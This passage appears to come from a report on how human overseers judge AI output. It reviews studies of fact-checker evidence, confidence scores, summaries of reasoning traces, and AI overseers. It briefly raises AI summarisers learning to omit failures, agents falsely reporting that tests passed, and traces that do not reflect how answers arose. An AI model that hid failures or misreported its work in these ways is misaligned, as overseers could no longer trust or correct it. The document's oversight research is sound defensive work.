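They then asked what people should see when judging sentences the AI is unsure about. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, judged these sentences. One group got no help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output, with repeated warnings that it could mislead. The table gives the results for three groups. Its last two columns, and the 45 per cent, are calculated from the published figures. These calculations count any rating that matched the AI's verdict as accepting it, even when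 the rater hadn't seen the verdict.

| What raters saw | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The AI's reasoning and verdict mostly made people more inclined to side with it, whether it was right or wrong. When people saw only the search results and quotes, they became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

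A wrong AI verdict did clear harm when it was shown with its reasoning (p < 0.001). A wrong verdict shown alone did less harm, and that effect could be due to chance. In a follow-up, people still over-relied on the AI when the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for accuracy of at least 80 per cent.

The benefit of quotes alone is less secure. They were the only one of nine kinds of help that did significantly better than no help (p = 0.023), which is not very strong evidence given nine comparisons. They were also not clearly better than the full output. In a more practised pool of workers judging the same 280 sentences, those without help were right 74.1 per cent of the time, and quotes brought no measurable improvement. Seeing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 per cent.

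Practice may also explain the study's best result. Overall accuracy was 91.3 per cent when raters judging the uncertain sentences saw search results and quotes, compared with 89.3 per cent when they had no help. But Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the raters who saw quotes may have been more experienced, because that round was open to everyone who had taken part before. In the later round, which drew both groups from the practised pool, accuracy was 90.5 per cent with quotes and 90.3 per cent without.

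People may also have little to add on other tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which builds on this study, explains that combining judgements helps only if people and AI make different errors and there is a way to exploit the difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI judgements improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the items.

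### Why selected evidence can still help

The program that reaches the wrong verdicts also selects the quotes. By Blackwell's theorem, a perfectly rational reader would do no worse for also seeing the verdict. Real raters did do worse when the verdict was wrong, so the explanation must lie in how people use it.

One likely reason is that the program can find the right page and then misread it. Suppose it finds a page that says when a bridge was designed and when it opened, and it confuses the two dates. A rater who sees the verdict may adopt the mistake, while one who sees only the quote has to read the dates herself. Jain and colleagues also suggest that the evidence may still be valid when the verdict is wrong.

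The selection rule was also fairly benign, since the researchers had trained the program to look for evidence both for and against each claim. Software confirmed that the quotes matched the web text word for word. Raters could follow the links and see the search results the program had picked its quotes from, so they could see some of what it had left out.

Letting raters select the evidence themselves wasn't obviously better. People who saw the search results without the chosen quotes were right 68.7 per cent of the time, about the same as with no help, and took longer than any other group. Their accuracy wasn't clearly worse than that of people who saw the quotes. Every form of help made people slower, so quotes need to improve accuracy enough to justify the extra reading time.

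Quotes don't help the rater catch an error if the search misses the one page that contradicts the sentence. She sees three supporting quotes and no sign that anything is missing. She could still search the web herself, but the quotes give her little reason to. The researchers didn't remove evidence on purpose, so their results can't show how often people would notice missing evidence.

### Overlooking a gap and misjudging it

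A reader may not notice that something is missing, or may notice but misjudge what it is. Enke's participants who averaged the visible numbers seem not to have noticed. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' game noticed but misjudged what was missing, and the clinicians who treated fewer patients after the model deferred may have done the same.

Someone who overlooks missing evidence needs a sign of it on the screen, such as a count ("4 of 6 documents"), an empty row where a document would have been, or a reminder like Enke's. Making the visible material easier to process may also help. Explaining the selection rule again probably won't, because Enke's participants already knew the rule and had answered questions about it.

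Someone who misjudges a gap needs to know what is usually left out. A column on VoxEU about voluntary disclosure urged policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence". An overseer could be helped in the same way by seeing the selection rule, feedback on what past omissions contained, or the error rate from an audit sample. Suppose the finance officer opens the claim for the €180 client dinner and reads "2 related claims not shown". She now knows that claims are hidden, but not whether to open them. If her threshold for checking is a 5 per cent chance that hidden claims would change the decision, she can leave them closed when audits put that chance at 2 per cent, but should open them when it is 20 per cent.

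In Enke's experiment, the 70 on the screen showed the control group that numbers were missing and gave them the right value to use. His reminder only drew attention to the missing numbers, and half the neglect remained. Some people may have ignored the reminder, while others may have thought about the missing numbers but got them wrong. A study of overseers could tell these groups apart by asking what they think is missing before asking how much of it is likely to be wrong.

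### When nobody is trying to persuade

Enke's findings carry over to AI systems more readily than the unravelling argument does. His participants got their information from a computer that followed a fixed rule and had nothing to gain, and they ignored hidden numbers even when the computer hid them at random. A summary that drops items only to save space could mislead an overseer in the same way. Overseers also seldom know the selection rule as exactly as his participants did, so even when they notice a gap, they can more easily misjudge what it means.

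A reader who follows the unravelling argument and assumes the worst about whatever is left out will often be wrong when the sender has no motive to hide bad news. Suppose an agent grades its own tasks from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common, and its summary mentions only some of them. If a length limit cuts tasks at random, the unmentioned ones average 3. If the summary lists only the highlights (the tasks graded 4 or 5), the rest average 2. If it lists only the problems (the tasks graded 1 or 2), the rest average 4. An overseer who assumed that every unmentioned task was a 1 would check too much in all three cases.

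Her scepticism wouldn't draw out more information either. Sceptical buyers push vendors with good products to disclose, but a program with a fixed rule leaves out the same things however its reader reacts, until a developer changes the rule. The information an AI system does report may also lack proof. The fact-checker's verified quotes are close to the certificate in the vendor example, because software had matched them to the web text. An agent's statement that all its tests passed is not that kind of proof, because a language model can write that whether or not it is true.

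An AI system can nevertheless favour good news without anyone intending it. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their outputs, and Jain and colleagues warn that when people can't judge the outputs reliably, this training may reward outputs that only look good. If raters prefer tidy reports to ones that list failures, a summariser could learn to leave the failures out. Its overseer would then receive slanted information, much as a buyer does from a seller.

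## Confidence scores that overstate, understate or mislead

A confidence score leaves out nearly everything about how an AI system reached its answer. A program that extracts data from a hotel bill may assign high confidence to the date and low confidence to the currency, and fail to read the tax, while its overseer sees only "80%". She can't tell from that number which fields are doubtful, but she can still use it if she knows how often answers with that score are wrong.

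### Shifted, flattened and reversed scores

A shifted score is too high or too low throughout. If claims scored 90 are right 70 per cent of the time and claims scored 70 are right 40 per cent of the time, the finance officer can still open the lowest-scoring claims first. A flattened score separates right outputs from wrong ones less well, as the green tick on her screen does. A reversed score is higher for outputs that are more likely to be wrong.

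*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives an extreme example of shifted confidence scores, in which someone reports 100 per cent confidence in every right answer and 99 per cent in every wrong one. This person is massively overconfident, but a reader who knew the pattern could spot every error.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish a score's calibration (whether answers given 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time) from its sensitivity (how well it separates right answers from wrong ones). Developers can often repair calibration by rescaling the scores, but improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training.

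Sensitivity, or how well an AI's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones, can matter more to an overseer than the AI's accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 60 per cent of questions, whether or not the AI is right, and sides with the AI only when its score suggests it is more likely to be right than they are. One AI is right 75 per cent of the time, but its right answers score higher than its wrong ones only 60 per cent of the time. Another is right 70 per cent of the time, and its right answers score higher 85 per cent of the time. Li and Steyvers' formula puts the person's accuracy at about 75 per cent with the first AI and 78 per cent with the second. In their experiment with 110 online participants, the less accurate AI also helped more in some cases.

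If a perfectly rational reader knows how a confidence score was shifted or completely reversed, she can undo the change, so by Blackwell's theorem she is no worse off. Flattening loses information when it gives different scores the same value. Real overseers seldom know how the scores were changed, so they have to learn it.

### Fifty trials with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct a misleading score. They recruited 200 people online and showed each 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI named the most common colour and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent. Participants judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether they were right. The score was the only useful clue because the colours were equally common.

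The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. The researchers drew its confidence scores from two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, and moved or swapped the curves between conditions. The second and third columns below are calculated from the curves.

| Condition | Typical score when right / wrong | Chance that a "60%" is right | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
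|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73 / 27 | 96% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88 / 50 | 1% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50 / 12 | over 99% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27 / 73 | 4% | 42% | 69% |

A reported 60 per cent therefore means the AI is almost certainly right in one condition and almost certainly wrong in another. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds are 0 at 50 per cent, about 0.41 at 60 per cent and about 1.39 at 80 per cent.

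On this scale, the curves have averages of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones in the standard condition, and 2 and 0 in the overconfident condition. Each curve has a standard deviation of 0.5. Since right and wrong answers are equally common, Bayes' rule gives:

log-odds that the AI is right = (distance between the averages / 0.5²) × (log-odds of the score − midpoint of the averages)

The distance is 2 in both conditions, so the first factor is 8. In the standard condition the midpoint is 0, so a score of 60 per cent gives 8 × 0.405 = 3.24, or 96 per cent. In the overconfident condition the midpoint is 1, so the same score gives 8 × (0.405 − 1) = −4.76, or about 1 per cent.

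The scores separated right answers from wrong ones well enough for an ideal observer to be correct on 97 per cent of trials. Participants fell well short of that, but by the end, shifting the scores hardly reduced their accuracy. Someone who accepted every answer with an overconfident score above 50 per cent would have been right about 75 per cent of the time. Participants reached 87 per cent, so they had learned to discount the scores. In the standard condition, the same rule would have been right about 98 per cent of the time before rounding, and participants who had to discover it by trial and error reached 86 per cent.

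People in the overconfident condition accepted 62 per cent of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19 per cent by the last ten trials. By then they accepted 92 per cent of its right answers, so they had become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more sceptical.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60 per cent or lower. In the reversed condition, 44 per cent of people were non-learners, compared with under 15 per cent in each of the other conditions.

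### How people update their reading of a score

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two adjustable numbers:

log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c)

Here c is the confidence the AI reports, and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The intercept b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers v at every score. The slope w is sensitivity to the score. If w is zero, the participant ignores the score, and if w is negative, a higher score lowers the participant's estimate.

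After each trial she compares what happened with what she expected. The outcome g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the prediction error is g − v. She then adjusts both numbers:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log-odds(c)

The learning rates α and β determine how much a single surprise changes an overseer's trust. They can differ between people, and between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

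Suppose a participant in the overconfident condition starts with baseline trust b = 0.6 and sensitivity w = 0.6, close to the estimated starting values. The AI reports 80 per cent confidence, which is 1.39 in log-odds. Her own log-odds that it is right are 0.6 + 0.6 × 1.39 = 1.43, or an 81 per cent chance. The AI is wrong, so her prediction error is −0.81. The group's learning rates after wrong answers were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so her b falls by 0.37 to 0.23 and her w falls by 0.06 to 0.54. The next time the AI reports 80 per cent, she gives it a 73 per cent chance of being right.

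A confident mistake therefore mostly lowered people's trust in the AI at every score. When the overconfident AI was right, people adjusted their sensitivity to its score more than their baseline trust, with a learning rate of 0.55 for sensitivity. Over 50 trials, baseline trust in this group fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. At the start, these people would have thought the AI more likely right than wrong at any score above about 22 per cent. By the end, that cut-off had risen to about 66 per cent, most of the way to the best cut-off of 75 per cent.

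In the reversed condition, learners ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, so they were reading the score in reverse. Non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had mostly stopped using it. That is safer than believing the score, but it discards a signal that could have made them right almost every time. The groups differed most when the AI was wrong, when learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as non-learners.

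The model matched 75 per cent of individual decisions on average, but it infers beliefs from yes-or-no answers. It assumes that someone who thinks the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being right will answer "correct" 80 per cent of the time, which is the probability matching that Bliss and colleagues saw with alarms. A participant with the same belief who sensibly always answered "correct" would look certain. The estimates of trust and sensitivity depend on this assumption, though the improvement in accuracy doesn't.

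### When people don't learn the answers

People did much worse without feedback in two online experiments from 2024, where they had to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After they answered, an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time gave its own answer with a confidence score, which averaged 60, 70 or 80 per cent depending on the group. Participants in the first experiment weren't told which answers were right. They tended to assume that the scores were accurate and had difficulty noticing when they weren't. Those with the overconfident AI accepted more of its wrong answers, while those with the underconfident AI rejected more of its right ones.

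In the second experiment, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave people feedback on ten practice photographs, followed by another 30 without feedback. Most people recognised the miscalibration, and those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers than the overconfident group in the first experiment. But they also rejected more of its right answers, and the AI improved their accuracy no more than it had in the first experiment. AI advice raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points in the well-calibrated group, compared with 8.0 in the overconfident group and 7.0 in the underconfident one.

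Participants with a miscalibrated AI lost trust in its answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as accurate as those given to the well-calibrated group. Losing trust in the scores was reasonable, but participants seem to have treated a fault in the scores as a fault in the whole system. Even those who had read that the AI was more accurate than its scores indicated followed it less than people whose AI was well calibrated.

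The wording may have made this worse. The message about overconfidence gave the example of an AI that is 90 per cent confident but right 70 per cent of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. The ten practice photographs were too few to correct that impression. The AI got seven right, and a well-calibrated AI with 80 per cent confidence on every photograph would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time.

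Labels can mislead people as much as percentages do. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles to solve before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was right on half the puzzles. The advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles, the label was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

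The published odds show both kinds of mistake. When people had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, about 12 per cent ended up with a wrong answer if the AI expressed low confidence, and 32 per cent if it expressed high confidence. When people had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, about 86 per cent were still wrong after low-confidence advice, and 35 per cent after high-confidence advice.

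Fregosi and colleagues describe this as the effect of good and bad calibration, but they classified each puzzle separately. Even a well-calibrated system is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high, so it would also produce harmful cases. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the misleading labels may have been on harder puzzles. Still, the experiment shows that people followed labels that were right only slightly more often than wrong, and that they would have done better to ignore those labels.

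Comparing the AI's confidence with her own may not protect an overseer from misleading scores, because her own confidence may depend on the AI's. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time and reported an average confidence of about 80 per cent, while people working alone were right 64 per cent of the time.

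In one experiment, people's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, but their accuracy did not improve. Among people who got no feedback, confidence stayed closer to the AI's after the AI was removed. Among those told after every prediction whether they had been right, the shift was smaller, and it was no longer clear by the final stage. The experiment had no control group that never used the AI, so some of the change may have come from practice. If the effect is real, an overseer who works for weeks with a program that reports high confidence could become more confident in their own judgement without becoming more accurate, and see less reason to check.

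### Longer explanations

Chatbots often give no confidence score, so readers judge an answer's reliability from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way. Its 301 participants read a language model's explanation of an answer and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

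The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, this confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations was higher for the right answer about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The explanations lost much of the information about which answers were likely to be right, and on multiple-choice questions they also left readers too confident.

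In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The longest versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 on this ability with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no difference. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned "I am sure" and "I am not sure" without regard to the model's real confidence.

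Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that expressed its confidence more accurately, by keeping only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People judged the reliability of these answers better and were less overconfident. But they were no more accurate when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because most didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. An overseer who can open a receipt or run a test can more easily act on her doubts.

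### The feedback an overseer would need

Li and Steyvers' participants learned quickly because they found out the truth right after every trial. The relation between scores and errors also stayed fixed, and the score was the only clue they had to interpret. Most overseers find out the truth late, if at all, and only for some cases.

The finance officer learns whether a claim was right only if she checks it. If she opens only claims that score below 70 per cent, she gets no feedback on the higher scores, where an overconfident agent's mistakes do the most damage. She may also take the absence of complaints to mean that a claim was right. Suppose the participant in the worked example never learned that the AI's answer was wrong and counted it as right. With the learning rates for right answers, her estimate of the chance that the next answer scored at 80 per cent is right would rise from 81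 to 84 per cent, whereas true feedback would have lowered it to 73. If the model holds outside the laboratory, hidden errors can increase an overseer's trust.

An audit sample can give accurate feedback across the whole range of scores, but one person would need a long time to learn from it. If an agent reports 80 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time, an overseer would have to check about 110 randomly chosen outputs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a test that wrongly flags a well-calibrated agent 5 per cent of the time.

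The company would do better to pool the audit results from all its overseers and correct the scores before anyone sees them. One standard method, Platt scaling, fits an intercept and a slope to cases with known answers, much as Li and Steyvers' participants seem to have done by trial and error. It can correct a steady shift in the scores and even a reversal. The company would have to do this again whenever an update changed how the agent's scores relate to its errors. Rescaling would also remove the need to warn overseers about miscalibration. In the photograph experiment, such a warning made participants doubt good answers as well as bad scores. But rescaling can't restore information lost when scores are flattened, and in that case the officer needs a better signal or has to check the claims directly.

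## Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many newer language models write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In it they restate the problem, try an approach, check it and often try another. Unlike a confidence score, the trace seems to show an overseer where an answer may have gone wrong. But the overseer often gets only a summary of the trace, or an explanation the model wrote after answering.

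### What users see instead of the trace

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of a model's reasoning trace, not the trace itself. DeepSeek's R1 model shows the whole trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss models show a readable commentary that is separate from the trace, and Palod and colleagues suspect the models may write this commentary after the answer. Someone who reads a short account of a model's reasoning therefore can't tell whether it condenses the trace or justifies the answer in hindsight.

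Raw traces are often too long to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens per maths question for one small model (roughly 11,000 words, or 45 minutes of reading). Much of a trace can be repetition. When Felder and colleagues gave R1 a history question that takes one subtraction to answer, 88 per cent of the steps in its trace were for checking and refining.

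A summary can remove the parts a reader would need for checking. Palod and colleagues print a trace for a calculus problem next to its summary. The trace contains a shortcut for a certain kind of integral, a doubt about whether the shortcut always holds, a fresh derivation of it, and the line-by-line integration. The summary keeps the shortcut and the result, but replaces the derivation with a statement that the shortcut applies, and most of the working with the words "After performing the necessary calculations". The summary misled nobody, because the answer was right. If there had been a slip, a reader who knew calculus could have found it in the trace, but with only the summary she would have had to do the integration herself. This is an example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

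### Judging answers to problems too hard to solve

Palod and colleagues tested how such texts affect people who can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, along with R1's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

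The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the question and R1's answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: the full reasoning trace, a second model's summary of the trace in under 250 words, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with reasons for and against. The researchers told the model that wrote the one-sided explanations to defend the answer whether or not it was right.

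| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Full trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

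The last three columns are arithmetic from the published rates. (The paper also prints its own figures for wrong answers accepted. They differ from these by about a point, and using them would change d′ by less than 0.1.)

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't fit this conclusion well. People with the full trace accepted 15 percentage points more right answers than people with the answer alone, but only about 2 points more wrong ones. They were more inclined to accept answers, as the lower c shows, but they also distinguished right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people with the two-sided explanation.

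Palod and colleagues claim in their introduction that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with no explanation, but their own figures also count against this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3 per cent for people who saw only the answer, and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent in the four groups who also saw some kind of explanation. They attribute the answer-only result to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups came from the same pool of people. The remaining support for their warning is that people accepted wrong answers slightly more often with a one-sided explanation (58 per cent) than with none (53 per cent).

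Even these differences may be chance. With about 200 judgements per group, a gap in accuracy would have to reach about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the largest gap is under 7. The real threshold is probably higher, because each person made eight judgements. People accepted more right answers when they saw the full trace or the one-sided explanation, and both increases just pass the equivalent test. The gap between the full trace and the summary doesn't, so the study can't establish that summarising the trace made it less useful to readers. The summary does seem to have helped little, since people who read it behaved almost like people who saw only the answer.

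D′ values this low mean that an overseer cannot rely on reading alone. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 10 per cent of outputs are wrong and the checking threshold is 5 per cent. If she accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the people who read summaries, 8.2 per cent of the outputs she accepted would be wrong. The figure would be 7.5 per cent with the full trace and 7.1 per cent with the two-sided explanation. All three figures are above the threshold, so she should still check every output she has accepted.

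After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but these ratings were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they said a trace had helped, they accepted 87 per cent of answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a mild warning sign, which a summariser could remove by turning the trace into fluent prose, though the study didn't test this. Participants rated one-sided explanations helpful most often (83 per cent of the time) and traces least often (56.5 per cent), although only the trace came from the process that produced the answer.

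### Arguments for and against

Readers told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with two-sided explanations and with the full trace, but the two-sided explanations didn't make them more inclined to accept answers. With two-sided explanations, readers accepted 47 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 32 per cent of right ones, compared with 55 and 24 per cent for readers of the trace. If these differences are real, an overseer for whom a missed error is much worse than a needless check would prefer the two-sided version.

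It isn't obvious why showing people a case against an answer should help, since the model that writes it doesn't know whether the answer is wrong. For the calculus problem, the case against consists mostly of mistakes someone could make. One of these, that getting one integral as −1 instead of 1 would lead to option B, is useful because it shows the reader exactly which line to check. Others are filler, such as the suggestion that software might miscalculate an exponential. The case against may help by giving people a few specific places to look, or any list of objections may make them hesitate. Hesitation alone would also have lowered acceptance of right answers. Acceptance of right answers instead rose by 7 points compared with seeing only the answer, though a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

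The two-sided explanation was also up to twice as long as the one-sided version, with 250 words for each side. Readers may learn to skip objections if a model writes them for every answer, right or wrong, but eight problems in 20 minutes are too few to show this.

### Steps that are missing

A summary leaves things out by design, so it matters how well people notice gaps in reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. They had a model explain step by step why the behaviour in each scenario was acceptable or unacceptable. They left some explanations intact and altered others by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Each of 800 online participants read one explanation, said whether it contained a factual or logical error, and rated from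 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Explanation | Said there was an error | Missed the error and gave a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | – |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

The last column counts people who missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. Park and colleagues call this high reliance, though nobody in the study had to act on the verdict. The figure for omitted steps is about twice the others, almost entirely because people missed omissions much more often. Among those who missed the error, the share giving a high rating was about 45 per cent for omissions, 47 per cent for contradictions and 39 per cent for inventions.

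People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 for intact explanations, while those who spotted one gave 1.99. Spotting an error may have lowered trust, but people who already distrusted the system may also have looked harder for errors.

Some of the missed omissions were probably harmless. Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have considered a missing step too obvious to mention, and a good summary leaves such steps out. But a reader can't judge whether a missing step was obvious until she has worked out what it was. Suppose the expense agent's reasoning is: "The receipt shows a client dinner. Policy allows client dinners. Approve." The finance officer can fill in that the amount was within the limit, but she may not think of the duplicate claim for the same dinner, because nothing in the reasoning brings it to mind.

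A reader of a summary is in a worse position than Park's participants, who could see the whole scenario and compare the reasoning with it. When a summary of a trace lacks a step, the model may never have produced that step, or the summariser may have cut it, perhaps along with a doubt about it. Because of selection neglect, many readers probably won't consider any of these possibilities.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Readers reported an error in 50.4 per cent of explanations full of words like "might" and "perhaps", 47.0 per cent of neutral ones, and 40.5 per cent of those full of words like "clearly" and "definitely". Agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include the intact explanations, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. A confident tone may also have made people less inclined to report errors but no worse at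 noticing them. Either way, a summariser that replaces "I think this holds, but let me check" with "this holds" would discourage scrutiny without raising any trust score a company might be monitoring.

### Reasoning that readers can follow

People are much better at evaluating a model's solutions when they can check each step. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 students check solutions to school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved each problem in six formats, and the researchers planted one error in about half of the solutions the students checked.

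| Format | Noticed an error | Found the right step | Intention to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 1.84 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2.44 |
| Majority vote of several solutions | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 2.30 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 2.64 |
| Series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 2.46 |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 2.48 |

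The third column covers only students who picked out a particular step. In the last column, 1 means "I would definitely verify it" and 5 means "I would not verify it".

Students noticed more than 90 per cent of the errors in every format, but the format made a large difference to whether they could locate the error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, 21 of 22 students chose the right step, compared with 12 of 21 when the solution began with a plan. Yet most students named the plan format as the most helpful overall. The formats weren't compared quite evenly, because in the factual questions only the smaller questions and the template contained planted errors. Lim and colleagues also emphasise that students raised more false alarms with the formats they liked, but the counts were small, with two false alarms in 26 error-free solutions for plain reasoning and five in 26 for the plan.

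Students were more inclined to verify direct answers than answers in any of the formats with visible reasoning. They gave these ratings for solutions without planted errors, so the lower intention to verify did no harm here. It may even have been warranted, since someone who has followed each step has already done some of the checking, but it would be a mistake if the reasoning only looked easy to follow.

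None of the six formats was a provider's summary of a trace, but the contrast with Palod's experiment suggests that a summary needs to preserve the working. Lim's students could do the arithmetic in each line, so they could check the visible steps. Palod's participants mostly couldn't check the steps and could only judge how convincing the text sounded. A summary that removes the working may leave even a capable reader with little else to judge.

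One remedy is to link each part of a summary to the steps it covers. Felder and colleagues built a program that divides a trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the first answer, and gives a one-sentence summary of each, which users can click to see the original steps. In a test with 18 people, users described the model's strategy better with this display than with the raw text, and most preferred it. They were no better at judging whether the answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged correctly with the raw trace, compared with 16 and 17 with the two versions of the display. The problems were so easy that there was almost no room to improve, so the test doesn't settle whether linked summaries help people catch errors.

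Companies also use AI models as overseers, and long accounts of reasoning can make these models more inclined to reject, the opposite of the effect on Palod's participants. In *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. As the accompanying account of the recommender's supposed checks grew from nothing to a detailed list, the models still rejected at least 99 per cent of the bad recommendations, but the share of good ones they rejected rose from 39 to 60 per cent. Their ability to tell good from bad (d′) changed little, from 2.4 to 2.7, so the main effect was a shift in the response criterion towards rejection, concentrated in three of the five models. The contrast can't show that humans and AI overseers differ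 in general, because no people took part and the models, unlike Palod's participants, were always shown a review that exposed each bad recommendation.

### What a reader can check

An overseer can learn about a model from a summary of its reasoning only if the summary matches the reasoning trace and the trace reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Either condition can fail on its own. A summary may be accurate even though the trace had little to do with the answer, or it may garble a trace that did lead to the answer.

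Anyone who has both the summary and the trace can check whether they match. The most useful things to look for are doubts, abandoned attempts and failed checks that the summary omits. Users of R1 can do this, and links like those in Felder's program make it quicker. If the provider withholds the trace, users can only look for contradictions within the summary or between the summary and the answer, which won't reveal omissions. The provider, or an outside auditor with access to the traces, could compare a random sample of summaries with their traces and publish how often a summary dropped something important.

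A second AI model could do some of that work, but it would need careful instructions. Park and colleagues asked AI models to find the same planted errors as their participants, and the models also had the most trouble with omissions. In a further test, models caught 31 per cent of the omissions when asked to look for errors in general. When asked to look for omissions specifically, they caught 90 per cent but also flagged half of the intact explanations. Those models had no fuller text to compare the explanations with, so checking a summary against its trace may be easier.

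It is harder to tell whether a trace reflects how the answer arose, because reading it more closely can't show this. Palod and colleagues cite research in which models didn't always follow their own traces, and other work that found only a loose link between correct traces and correct answers. An experimenter can test a stated reason by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes too, and an overseer can sometimes do a crude version of this. Suppose the expense agent approves a hotel bill "because the rate is below the €180 limit". The finance officer could submit a test copy of the claim with a rate of €220. If the agent approves that as well, the limit can't have been the deciding factor. If it rejects the copy, the stated reason has passed one test, but the agent may still ignore the limit on other claims.

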